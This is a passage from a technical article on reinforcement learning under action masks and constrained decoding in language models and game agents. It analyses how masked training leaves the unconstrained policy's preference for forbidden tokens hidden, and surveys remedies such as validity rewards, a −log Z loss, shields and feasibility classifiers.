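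| Masked probability of the rewarded token | Z | π(f) | Most probable token without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | f |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.82 | f |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 | f |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.73 | f |
| 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.56 | f |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.48 | rewarded token |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.23 | rewarded token |

A run that rewards a starts in the row where π^m(a) is 0.75. By the time π^m(a) reaches 0.99, the logit of a has risen from 1.10 to 2.85 and that of b has fallen from 0 to −1.75. The exponentials of the allowed tokens' logits now sum to 17.4 instead of 4, so the probability of f has fallen from 0.80 to 16/33.4 = 0.48. With the mask, 99% of rollouts receive the reward, but without it the model still picks f about half the time.

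If a run instead rewards b, it starts in the row for 0.25. At first the two allowed tokens become more equal, and Z falls to 0.18. By the time the masked success rate has risen from 25% to 75%, f has returned to exactly its starting value of 0.80.

Longer training reduces f further, but very slowly, because the expected gradient on the allowed logits is π^m(a) × π^m(b), which shrinks as the masked policy improves. With a learning rate of 1 and advantages not divided by their standard deviation, about 50 expected updates bring π^m(a) from 0.75 to 0.99, but bringing f below 1% takes more than 400,000. With groups of four rollouts, 96% of groups at π^m(a) = 0.99 contain only a and produce no update.

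Greedy decoding without the mask always returns f at a masked probability of 0.98 but a at 0.99, because the logit of a has just overtaken that of f. A developer who ran only greedy tests at 0.99 would conclude that the model had stopped preferring f, although sampling would still produce f 48% of the time.

The final probability of f depends on its starting probability. Training to 0.99 divides the odds of f against the allowed tokens by about 4.35, whatever those odds were. A model that starts with f at probability 0.01 ends with it at 0.002, while a model that starts at 0.9999 ends at 0.9996. These models produce the same masked rollouts throughout training.

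Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?*, give a formula relating masked and unmasked accuracy. If the mask allows the correct answer, the masked accuracy equals the unmasked accuracy divided by the product of Z along that answer. For the toy example after training, this is 0.516 / 0.521 = 0.99, a gap of 47 points. The gap was smaller in one of their experiments, where Qwen3-32B extracted final answers from the reasoning of six smaller models and the mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. But Qwen3-32B had not trained under that mask, and a developer can't assume that a small gap before masked training will remain small afterwards.

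Changing the mask can expose the same preference as removing it. If a new schema allows f, the trained model will choose f 48% of the time under the new mask. Tuccio and colleagues list this kind of dependence on the grammar as a limitation of GrammarRL, which must be retrained whenever the grammar changes.

### Shared weights

In a language model, the logit of the masked token f is w_f · h, where w_f is the vector of output weights for f and h is the vector that represents the prefix. Masked updates change h, so the logit of f still changes, although Lassoued and colleagues call masking "gradient-free".

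In the example, the expected gradient on h is 0.1875 × (w_a − w_b), which points towards the output weights of the rewarded token and away from those of the other. To first order, a step in this direction changes the logit of f in proportion to

w_f · (w_a − w_b)

The forbidden token's logit therefore rises if its output weights resemble those of the rewarded token more than those of the unrewarded one. For example, a schema that requires the lowercase `true` may forbid `True`, and a model probably represents these two tokens similarly. Rewarding `true` could then also raise the logit of `True`.

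The effect can be large. Suppose that only h changes, that w_a and w_b are perpendicular unit vectors, and that w_f · (w_a − w_b) is 0.8. The logit of f then rises 0.8 times as much as the logit of a. When π^m(a) reaches 0.99, f still has a probability of 0.79, almost the same as at the start. At the same point, f has a probability of 0.18 if the product is −0.8, and it had 0.48 with independent logits, even though the masked policy and its rewards are the same in all three cases.

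The output weights w_f can also change if the mask allows f at another prefix. An update to w_f at that prefix also changes the logit of f at this one, in proportion to the dot product of the two prefix vectors. If the vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, an update that raises the logit by 0.10 where f is allowed raises it by 0.08 where f is masked. Rewarding a closing brace at the end of a JSON object could therefore make it more likely at earlier positions, where it is illegal.

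Zabounidis and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in game-playing agents, using the last layer before the action logits. Under masked training, the correlation between the features of states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid stayed near 0.8. Much of what such an agent learns about an action in one kind of state should therefore carry over to the other. Depending on what the agent learns, the unconstrained policy may drift toward the forbidden action or away from it, and the mask hides the drift in both cases.

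### Prefixes that training never reaches

Without the mask, a single forbidden token leaves the model continuing from a prefix that no masked rollout could have contained. If the model opens a JSON response with "Here is" instead of a brace, its behaviour from there comes from earlier training, plus any drift caused by RL updates to the shared weights. A banned-word list that blocks the opening words of a harmful answer also prevents the model from learning, during RL, to stop after starting one.

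Small probabilities of sampling an illegal token compound over a long response. If a response has ten positions like the trained example, each with a legal-token probability Z of 0.52, and no risk of an illegal token elsewhere, only about 0.15% of unmasked responses are fully legal.

Experiments with safety shields give some evidence that agents need to encounter these situations. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents trained to play a competitive version of the game Snake with a shield that blocked risky moves. The shielded agents earned more reward during training. But with the shield off, over 1,000 games each, the agent trained without a shield did better than all the agents trained with one. The paper also tested "informed" shields, which gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. These agents still learned the safety objective less well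 than the unshielded agent.

A missing penalty therefore can't fully explain the result. The paper suggests that an early block separates the penalised action from the accident it could cause, which makes the danger harder to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a similar problem in other environments, where an agent relies too much on its shield if the shield is removed suddenly. That paper proposes removing the shield gradually, so that the agent receives negative rewards for unsafe actions while it is still learning.

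### KL penalties

A KL penalty to the reference model can keep forbidden tokens likely. Let π^f be the unconstrained policy restricted to the forbidden tokens and rescaled to sum to one, as π^m is for the allowed ones. The KL divergence over the full vocabulary then splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(Z ‖ Z_ref) + Z × KL(π^m ‖ π^m_ref) + (1 − Z) × KL(π^f ‖ π^f_ref)

The first part compares how the two models divide probability between allowed and forbidden tokens:

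KL(Z ‖ Z_ref) = Z log(Z / Z_ref) + (1 − Z) log((1 − Z) / (1 − Z_ref))

The second part compares their preferences among allowed tokens, and the third their preferences among forbidden ones.

For the example trained to 0.99, with the original model as the reference, the parts are:

| Part | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Allowed against forbidden | 0.25 |
| Within the allowed tokens | 0.13 |
| Within the forbidden tokens | 0 |
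| Total | 0.38 |

Two-thirds of the penalty thus comes from making the forbidden token less likely. The last part is zero only because the example has a single forbidden token.

The reward under the mask doesn't depend on Z, so it can't offset this charge. If the trainer computes the full penalty exactly, the penalty alone determines where Z finally settles, however small its coefficient. For a fixed masked policy, the penalty is smallest when

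Z / (1 − Z) = Z_ref / (1 − Z_ref) × exp(−KL(π^m ‖ π^m_ref))

With π^m(a) held at 0.99, this gives Z = 0.16, down from 0.20. The forbidden token's probability therefore rises from 0.80 before training to 0.84. This happens because the second part of the penalty, which measures changed preferences among the allowed tokens, scales with Z, so the model can reduce it by giving those tokens less probability overall. This prediction comes from the formula alone and assumes independent logits and enough training for Z to settle.

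In practice, trainers usually estimate the penalty from the sampled tokens, and then the outcome depends on the estimator. The formula introduced with GRPO takes the reference probability divided by the current one, subtracts the logarithm of that quotient, and subtracts 1. Applied to unmasked probabilities of tokens drawn from the current masked policy, its expected gradient contains the term

(1 − Z_ref / Z) × ∇log Z

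Minimising the penalty moves Z toward the reference value, so this estimator keeps Z at its old value of 0.20 instead of lowering it to 0.16.

If the trainer computes both policies under the mask, only KL(π^m ‖ π^m_ref) remains. The penalty then does not constrain Z, so the probability of f can fall or drift as in the previous sections.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies GRPO's estimator of the KL penalty by the probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy. DeepSeek made this correction because the original estimator's gradient is biased and can put very large weights on tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. Since DeepSeek's trainer also applies the saved sampling mask to the current policy, the corrected penalty has no direct gradient on the logits of the masked tokens.

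### Entropy bonuses

Many RL programs also add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The bonus is meant to keep the model exploring. Entropy splits in the same way as the KL divergence:

H(π) = H(Z) + Z × H(π^m) + (1 − Z) × H(π^f)

H(Z) is the entropy of the two-way choice between allowed and forbidden. With the preferences inside each set held fixed, the derivative with respect to Z is

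log((1 − Z) / Z) + H(π^m) − H(π^f)

A negative value means the bonus rewards a lower Z. In the original three-token example, the derivative is 1.39 + 0.56 − 0 = 1.95, so an entropy bonus would take probability away from f, which has more than the amount that would maximize entropy.

With a real vocabulary, the result is usually the opposite once Z is near one. Suppose a grammar allows two tokens, the model gives each a probability of one half, and the other 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary are forbidden. The entropy is 0.69. If the model moves 1% of its probability from the allowed tokens to the forbidden ones and spreads it evenly, the entropy rises to 0.86. Shifting probability between the two allowed tokens can't raise the entropy, because they are already equally likely. An unmasked entropy bonus therefore rewards the model for moving probability to forbidden tokens.

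In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that such leaks do more harm in longer responses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using PPO with entropy coefficients of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but all three reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens and above. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, with a 512-token limit, the largest coefficient reduced accuracy from a baseline of 64.12% to nearly zero.

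The proposed explanation is that a response avoids invalid tokens for T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T if the policy gives those tokens a total probability of ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, about 60% of 512-token responses would contain no invalid tokens, but only 0.03% of 8,192-token responses would.

*TRE* sampled without truncation in its main experiments, so leaked tokens appeared in the rollouts and the reward could discourage them. Those tokens would never appear under a sampling mask, so the reward would remain high and the leak would show up only in a test without the mask.

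The size of the coefficient can matter a lot. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode by step 40, and the model's distribution for the first token became nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary. A coefficient of 0.001 did not have this effect.

Both papers therefore compute entropy only over the model's most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. *TRE* uses either the top two tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Jiang and colleagues use a top-p set, apply the entropy bonus only at high-entropy positions, and use the initial entropy as the target instead of the maximum. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, majority-vote accuracy was 54.6% with their method and 49.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus. *On Entropy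 Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar restriction, on the grounds that a bonus computed over the full vocabulary pushes all tokens towards equal probability.

These restrictions protect against a long tail of improbable tokens, but not against a forbidden token with high probability. In the example trained to 0.99, the two most probable tokens are a at 0.52 and the forbidden token f at 0.48, so an entropy bonus over the top two would hold both near one half. If a rule from outside the model sets the mask, the bonus should cover only the tokens that the rule allows. The bonus is then H(π^m), which gives the forbidden logits no direct gradient.

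### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested what happens when the mask is removed after training. Their agents gathered resources in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and earned a reward of 1 for each resource they harvested and another 1 for each one they returned to the base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent chose a unit to command, an action type and several parameters.

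The experiment compared four treatments:

- Masking applied the same mask in sampling and in the gradient.
- Masking removed trained agents in the same way but evaluated them without the mask.
- Mismatched masking used the mask only in sampling.
- The penalty treatment had no mask. It gave a reward of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action.

The agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps on each of four map sizes, with four random seeds. The mask covered only the unit to command and the target of an attack, so agents could still choose other invalid parameters, such as an impossible direction. Agents selected a unit by its location, so larger maps made the masked part of the problem harder. Usually only two units were available, so a random choice of location was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.34% of the time on the largest.

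The table gives the average return over the last ten games and the number of times per game that agents without the mask selected an invalid unit.

| Map | Masking | Masking removed | Invalid selections after removal | Mismatched masking | Penalty of −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 128.8 | 40.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165.1 | 40.0 | 1.0 |
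| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150.1 | 38.5 | 0.5 |

With the mask on, the agents looked equally good on every map. Removing it reduced their return by 16% on the smallest map and by 57% on the two largest. On those two maps, they spent at least three-quarters of the available steps on invalid selections. The agents still produced useful behaviour, as Huang and Ontañón emphasise.

Their unconstrained policies had learned a good deal about valid units. Assuming the games on the largest map ran for all 200 steps, about 25% of selections were valid, some 70 times the rate of random choice. Independent logits would not easily produce this. With two valid units, 574 invalid locations and equal starting logits, training the masked policy to give one valid unit 99% probability would raise Z only to about 1.7%. Either the masked policies were far more certain than that, or the shared weights moved probability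 towards the valid units, and the experiment doesn't show which.

By contrast, on the three larger maps, the agents trained with penalties learned to avoid invalid units but not to gather resources. Any penalty brought invalid selections close to zero in nearly every setting, but no version earned an average return above 1 on those maps. Even on the smallest map, a penalty of −1 led to a return of zero, probably because it discouraged exploration. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training period on every map, while agents with penalties took between 1.4% and 1.9% on the largest map.

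Mismatched agents changed their policy more between updates, and they also learned more slowly as the maps grew. On the four maps, from smallest to largest, they needed 12%, 14%, 31% and 49% of the training period to solve the task, while masked agents needed 9%, 11%, 11% and 18%.

Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from agents trained with matching masks. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the extra ∇log Z term led agents trained with mismatched masks to avoid invalid units, or whether updates after bad outcomes cancelled that effect by raising those units' probability.

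Invalid actions also did less harm in the game than they would in text generation. An invalid selection wasted a step, after which the agent could try again from nearly the same position, so agents on the 16 × 16 map could make 165 invalid selections in a game and still earn 17 points. A forbidden token in a response stays in the prefix and affects everything that follows. If a parser rejects the whole response after one error, a language model with a similar rate of invalid choices would almost never succeed.

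### Chess and language models

*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a supervised experiment in chess, comes closer to the language-model setting because it trains a transformer to predict moves as tokens. The model predicts the source square, destination square, piece type and any promotion separately. During training, a hard mask removed clearly impossible options, such as source squares that held none of the player's pieces. Validation always used the full set of options.

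After 30 minutes of training, a 47.7-million-parameter model trained with the mask had a validation loss of 6.43, while one trained without it had a loss of 3.34. On geometric average, the masked model gave the moves people actually played about 22 times less probability. The identity log π = log π^m + log Z suggests why. If the two models were equally good at choosing among the permitted options, the probabilities the masked model gave to those options, multiplied over the four predictions, came to at most about 5%. A third model, trained with a small penalty on illegal probability instead of a mask, also had a loss of 3.34.

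Badanin ran each version once, using supervised training without rewards. The model also started from random weights, so it had not already learned to give illegal options low probability. Pretraining makes most nonsensical tokens unlikely, so a mask that forbids only those would probably harm a pretrained language model less. This does not apply when the mask forbids tokens that pretraining made likely.

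No published study appears to train a language model with RL under a hard constraint and then report how it behaves without that constraint. GrammarRL keeps its grammar on in every evaluation. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) trains a language model to recommend items by generating their titles, and applies the same mask of valid titles in training and in use. That is sensible for a recommender that should never name an item outside the catalogue, but it leaves the unconstrained policy untested.

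Such a test would add little compute to an existing run, since the allowed masses of the masked rollouts can already be used to estimate how often the model would produce a valid response without the mask. Generating a few hundred responses without the mask would also show what the model writes after its first forbidden token, which the masked rollouts can't show.

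## Ways to train the unconstrained policy away from forbidden tokens

A developer who always deploys the model with its training mask may have no reason to change the unconstrained policy. The mask removes forbidden tokens however probable they are, and the masked gradient improves the behaviour that users see. Training under the constraint also has other benefits. In the control tasks of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a safety shield learned near-optimal strategies for acting under it. Agents that received the shield only after training could suffer more from its interventions, because their strategies might depend on actions that it blocks. Stappert and colleagues describe a load-management problem in which agents learned to manage the load only when a mask guided them. A mask also guarantees that the model won't produce forbidden tokens,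 which a penalty can't do because it only changes their probabilities.

The unconstrained policy matters if the mask may be missing, wrong or too slow. Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of a robot that trains in simulation, where the program can list the valid actions, and then runs on hardware without such a list. Stappert and colleagues found that an overly restrictive mask can lower performance by excluding better actions. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) measured up to six times the latency when they enforced a JSON schema with Outlines, a library for constrained decoding. A developer may also want a model that avoids harmful output without a mask.

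Training can help only with rules the model can infer from the prompt and prefix. In factory scheduling, for example, Lassoued and colleagues use a mask for machine breakdowns, which are external events, and train the policy network to approximate the schedule's fixed rules. Training can teach a language model to follow a schema in the prompt, but not to avoid a list of banned words written after training.

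### The update on a forbidden logit

The remedies differ in how strongly they lower the logit of a forbidden token. The table applies them to the three-token example, in which the legal tokens *a* and *b* earn rewards of 1 and 0 and the forbidden token *f* has a probability of 0.80. In the third column, *a* is still three times as likely as *b*, but Z is only 0.0001. All values are derived using a learning rate and loss weights of 1.

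| Remedy | Update on f, Z = 0.2 | Update on f, Z = 0.0001 | Language-model results without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked rollouts, f earns 0 | −0.12 | −0.000075 | Yes |
| Unmasked rollouts, f earns −1 | −0.28 | −0.00017 | Yes, with other reward scales |
| Loss of −log Z | −0.80 | −1.00 | None known |
| Replace f, credit it with the replacement's reward | 0 | 0 | None known |
| Replace f, subtract a penalty of 1 | −0.16 | −0.0001 | None known |
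| Supervised training on masked outputs | −0.80 | −1.00 | Only with valid outputs from other sources |
| Half masked, half unmasked rollouts | −0.18 | −0.19 | None known |

### Unmasked rollouts with a validity reward

The most direct remedy is to turn the mask off during training and have the reward function score invalid responses. The expected update on a forbidden token f is then the probability of f times the difference between the reward for f and the mean reward. Sampling and differentiation use the same policy, so a baseline does not cancel the penalty.

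A pass-or-fail validator gives a weak training signal at low Z, because nearly every rollout in a group is invalid and gets the same score. Tuccio and colleagues cite this as a reason to train GrammarRL only on valid outputs. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) address it with partial credit in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They collected about 40,000 JSON schemas and trained Llama models, without a mask, to write JSON that fits them. The model generates several responses per schema, and a validator scores each by its share of correct tokens. If the JSON does not parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks the rest. The trainer adds a learned reward model's score, compares each response's total with the mean of the others and updates the policy with PPO.

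The table shows the percentage of test outputs that passed every check, under greedy decoding.

| Model | Original | Supervised training | Schema Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.51 | 56.48 | 72.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.45 | 60.59 | 79.67 |

Not all of this gain comes from avoiding tokens that a mask would forbid. Some tests include instructions in ordinary language, such as encoding a given phrase in base64, which a mask built from the schema would not enforce. The subtask on complex schemas is closer to what a mask enforces, and on it the 8B model improved from 64.26% to 90.48%, still failing about one time in ten.

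In an ablation on the 3B model after 10,000 samples, partial credit helped modestly, with a score of 31.15% under a pass-or-fail reward and 35.59% under the finer validator. Letting the model write comments about the structure before each part of the JSON raised the score to 44.89%. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a function-calling test, the 8B model scored higher after RL (70.10%) than after supervised training (52.69%), but the 3B model scored lower (57.00% versus 64.10%).

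Partial credit is risky when the reward also measures quality. If f scored 0.9 for being nearly valid, it would outscore the average legal answer, which scores 0.75, and its logit would rise by 0.024. Hu and Wu's reward narrowly avoids this problem. It is a weighted sum of scores for required keys, valid JSON, formatting, correct content and length. With their weights, valid JSON with all the required keys scores at least 1.99, while text that does not parse scores at most 1.90.

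Hu and Wu used this reward with GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON. After 250 steps, 92.1% of its outputs parsed, compared with 72.1% after supervised training. Their stricter measure of structural accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.7%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trained the model to prefer valid JSON over invalid JSON, reached 82.5% on that measure. Outlines reached 99.8%, and all of its outputs parsed. GRPO thus removed most of the parsing errors that remained after supervised training on this narrow task, but about 8% of outputs still did not parse.

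### Lowering forbidden probability directly

A trainer can lower forbidden logits without sampling forbidden tokens by adding the loss −log Z at each step of a masked rollout. Computing this loss requires only the full logits and the mask. Minimising it moves the logits along ∇log Z, which is (0.60, 0.20, −0.80) in the example. Mismatched masking contains the same term but multiplies it by the advantage, so the term changes sign when a legal answer has a negative advantage. The separate loss always pushes forbidden logits down, and subtracting a baseline from the reward does not cancel it.

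The loss also gives a strong gradient when Z is small, unlike a validity reward. If every legal token earned 1 and every forbidden one 0, the expected reward would be Z, and its gradient would be Z × ∇log Z. Taking the logarithm removes the factor Z, so the update at Z = 0.0001 is about −1 instead of almost zero.

The losses over a whole response add up to −log W, where W is the product of the allowed masses. If every masked rollout finishes, the average of W over those rollouts equals P_valid, the chance that an unmasked response would be valid. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of −log W is at least −log P_valid. So if training brings the average loss per response down to 0.05, at least e^(−0.05), or about 95%, of unmasked responses to those prompts would be valid.

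As a side effect, the loss also changes the relative probabilities of the legal tokens. It raises a's logit three times as much as b's, only because a was already three times as likely. With independent logits and small steps, following this loss alone until Z reaches 0.99 would raise the masked probability of a from 0.75 to 0.97. The loss doesn't depend on reward, so if b were the better answer, the policy gradient would have to counteract this shift toward a.

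Supervised training on masked outputs has the same expected gradient as the −log Z loss, because ∇log π averages to ∇log Z over tokens drawn from the masked policy. The loss computes that average exactly, while sampled outputs add noise. In supervised training, keeping only the outputs with high rewards removes the side effect. Training on only a or only b lowers the logit of f by the same 0.80, and the reward determines which legal token gains.

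Lu and colleagues could not get enough valid examples for complex schemas from either automatic JSON generators or prompted models. Masked sampling would also solve this problem, because its outputs are valid whenever they finish. But some are poor, like the calls to `matrix_power` that a mask forced on a code model, and training on masked outputs without filtering them would reinforce the mask's distortions.

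#### The loss in probabilistic logic shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar formula for a different policy. Its shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the shielded policy is π^m and the unshielded policy's probability of acting safely is Z. The method differentiates the log-probability under the shielded policy and adds a loss of −log P(safe), where P(safe) is the probability that the *shielded* policy acts safely.

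With a hard mask that chance is always 1, so the loss and its gradient are zero. Suppose a and b are certainly safe in the three-token example. The update on f then depends on the safety value of f and on which policy the loss uses:

| Safety of f | Loss on the shielded policy | Loss on the unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.51 |
| 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Yang and colleagues note that, under perfect safety information, their method reduces to the shielded policy gradient alone. A grammar mask provides perfect information about which tokens are forbidden, so a developer who copied their loss for one would leave the forbidden logits unchanged. Lowering those logits requires a loss that uses the unconstrained policy.

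In their tests on three games, combining the loss with the shielded gradient gave 15.5% fewer safety violations than the shielded gradient alone when the sensors were noisy. This supports using the loss where safety is uncertain. But the agents kept their shields, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would behave without them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the shield to behaviours that last several steps, using a learned estimate of the chance that the whole behaviour stays safe. On one navigation map, this reduced violations by 83% compared with an agent that treated safety as a constraint on its objective. This method also reweights choices while the shield is on.

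### Replacing a forbidden choice

Some shields let the agent choose first and then replace an unsafe action. A language-model version would draw a token from the unconstrained policy and, if the token was forbidden, draw again from the masked policy. The text would have the same distribution as a masked rollout, but the trainer would also have a record of the forbidden tokens drawn from the unconstrained policy.

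*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes two ways to score the original choice. The agent can assign it a punishment, or it can assign it the reward that followed the replacement. In the three-token example, the replacement for f earns 0.75 on average. The expected updates on the original choices are:

| Reward for choosing f | Update on a, b, f |
|---|---|
| The replacement's reward | (0.04, −0.04, 0) |
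| The replacement's reward minus 1 | (0.16, 0.00, −0.16) |

Without a penalty, choosing f is as good as choosing an average legal token, so training does not push its probability down. If the shield always substituted a, the best token, then choosing f would earn 1 and its logit would rise by 0.04, so the model would learn to rely on the shield's correction. The 2017 paper concludes that the shield must remain active after training in both variants, because a penalty discourages unsafe choices but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them.

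Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of recording such an intervention for training:

- *Naive* pairs the original action with the reward of the action that the environment executed.
- *Adaption penalty* does the same but subtracts a penalty whenever the shield intervened.
- *Safe action* pairs the executed action with its own reward.
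- *Both* uses the penalised original and the executed action.

For a language model trained with unmasked log-probabilities, the *safe action* record amounts to mismatched masking, because the executed tokens follow π^m. The sign of the update on f then depends on the advantage. The *adaption penalty* record avoids that problem, and it improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The safety check stayed on in those experiments, so the improvement does not show that the agents could do without it. Penalties for blocked actions were not enough in the Snake experiment described earlier.

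Replacement can make the first forbidden token less likely, but it gives the model no practice in recovering from one.

### Mixing masked and unmasked rollouts

A batch can mix masked and unmasked rollouts. The masked ones provide valid answers even when Z is tiny, and the unmasked ones show what happens after the policy samples a forbidden token. How much the masked rollouts help depends on how the trainer computes the baseline.

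Suppose half the rollouts in each group are sampled with the mask, f gets a reward of 0, and the trainer uses unmasked log-probabilities for all rollouts. The average reward is 0.75 for the masked half and 0.15 for the unmasked half, so a shared baseline is 0.45. The masked rollouts then have an average advantage of 0.30, which multiplies ∇log Z and gives an update of −0.24 on f. The unmasked half contributes −0.12, so the average update is −0.18. With a separate baseline for each half, the masked half contributes 0 on average, and the average update is −0.06.

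The shared baseline works because it compares valid answers with the failures the model would have produced without the mask. At Z = 0.0001 the unmasked half gets almost no reward, and the update is still −0.19. As Z approaches 1, the two halves get similar rewards and the extra push fades. Because the masked half has no importance weights, the update at low Z is closer to imitating the better masked answers, and it is not the true gradient of the unconstrained reward. Each bad answer b still pushes f up, because its advantage is −0.45.

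Lassoued and colleagues describe three earlier methods that keep two policies, a masked one that acts and a raw one that still gives invalid actions some probability. One method updates the raw policy with importance weights, another trains only the masked policy, and the third trains both with a combined loss. These methods come from work on ordinary action spaces, and apparently no one has published an experiment that tests such a combined loss on a language model's unmasked output.

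### Penalties that spread to legal positions

Any method that lowers a token's logit in states where the token is forbidden can also lower it in states where the token is needed. Zabounidis and colleagues analyse this effect in agents trained without a mask. They write the logit of action a in state s as φ(s) · w_a, the dot product of the state's feature vector and the action's weight vector, as in a language model's output layer.

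Their theorem concerns an action that is invalid in every state the agent has visited but valid in a state s\* that it has not yet reached. All n actions start with equal probability. The theorem has two conditions:

- *Dominance gap:* in every visited state, the invalid action has a lower expected return than the best valid action.
- *Feature alignment:* the features of s\* have a positive dot product with the average features of the visited states, weighted by c(s) = π(a | s) × |A(s, a)|.

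Let κ be the learning rate times that dot product at one training step, and K_T the sum of κ over T steps. Then

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

The argument has four steps:

1. In the visited states, the invalid action has a negative advantage, so the expected update lowers its logit.
2. The update changes w_a, which all states share. Under feature alignment, the logit at s\* therefore falls by κ as well.
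3. The logit changes of all the actions add up to zero. Starting from equal logits, the sum of their exponentials cannot fall below its initial value.
4. The action's own exponential has shrunk by a factor of exp(−K_T), which gives the bound.

The dominance gap does not guarantee the negative advantage that the first step of the proof needs. An action has a negative advantage if it is worse than the policy's average, and an action can be worse than the best one but still better than average. Suppose the policy chooses a with probability 0.05, b with probability 0.15, and f with probability 0.80, and their rewards are 1, −1, and 0. The mean reward is −0.10, so f has a positive advantage even though a is much better. The rest of the proof holds if one assumes the negative advantage directly.

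The bound is exponential in K_T, which may grow slowly, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in training steps. Each κ contains π(a | s), which shrinks as the action becomes rarer in the visited states. With a single visited state and a constant advantage, K_T grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound falls roughly like one over the number of steps.

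The measured effect is nonetheless large. The fall in the probability of "descend" in Craftax, described earlier, would correspond to a K_T of about 5.4. In MiniHack, another game, the probability of "open door" next to a closed door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Craftax has no explicit penalty for invalid actions, which only waste a step. That was enough to suppress them, and a penalty would widen the gap.

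An entropy bonus sets a lower limit on the probability, but the limit can be too small to matter. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the formula gives a limit of exp(−10,000).

The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because a pretrained model starts far from equal probabilities and its features change during training, but the same mechanism could still operate. If a trainer penalises closing braces in the middle of JSON objects and the model rarely reaches the end of an object, the brace may become less likely at the end too. Masked rollouts reduce this risk for the −log Z loss and for supervised training, because they continue to positions where the brace is legal and the update can raise its probability.

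### Predicting the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose feasibility classification, which trains the agent under the true mask and adds a small output for each action that predicts from the shared features whether the action is valid. The mask supplies the labels for these predictions, and the method does not act on the forbidden logits themselves. If the true mask is unavailable after training, the agent removes every action whose predicted chance of being valid is 0.5 or less.

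The classification loss changes the features instead of the action logits. Masked training alone left a correlation of 0.8 between the features of valid and invalid states, and adding the loss lowered it to about 0.4. The most successful version weights each prediction by how much an error would change the policy, so it concentrates on actions the agent might take.

The table gives average returns in Craftax for three network architectures, with four random seeds each.

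| Network | Trained without a mask | Masked, then without the true mask | Masked with classifier, true mask | Masked with classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with transformer | 43.9 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The classifier prevents masked agents from collapsing when they lose their mask. With predicted masks, the classifier agent scored 43.2, about 11% below its score of 48.8 under the true mask. The paper's headline comparison is a 2% difference from the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without any mask. Agents without a mask suffered from suppression early in training but recovered to roughly the same final score as the classifier agent with predicted masks. The classifier also provides an explicit prediction of validity that a developer can inspect and correct.

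Weighting the errors mattered. With a standard loss that ignores their effect on the policy, the hybrid network scored only 21.2 under predicted masks.

All of these experiments used games with at most 43 actions, symbolic observations and exact validity labels. A grammar could supply equally exact labels for a language model at every prefix, but the classifier would be much larger. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a feature vector of 4,096 numbers, a separate linear output for each token would need about 614 million weights. At the 99% accuracy that Zabounidis and colleagues report, the classifier could misjudge 1,500 tokens at every step, and a single forbidden token in the response would make it invalid.
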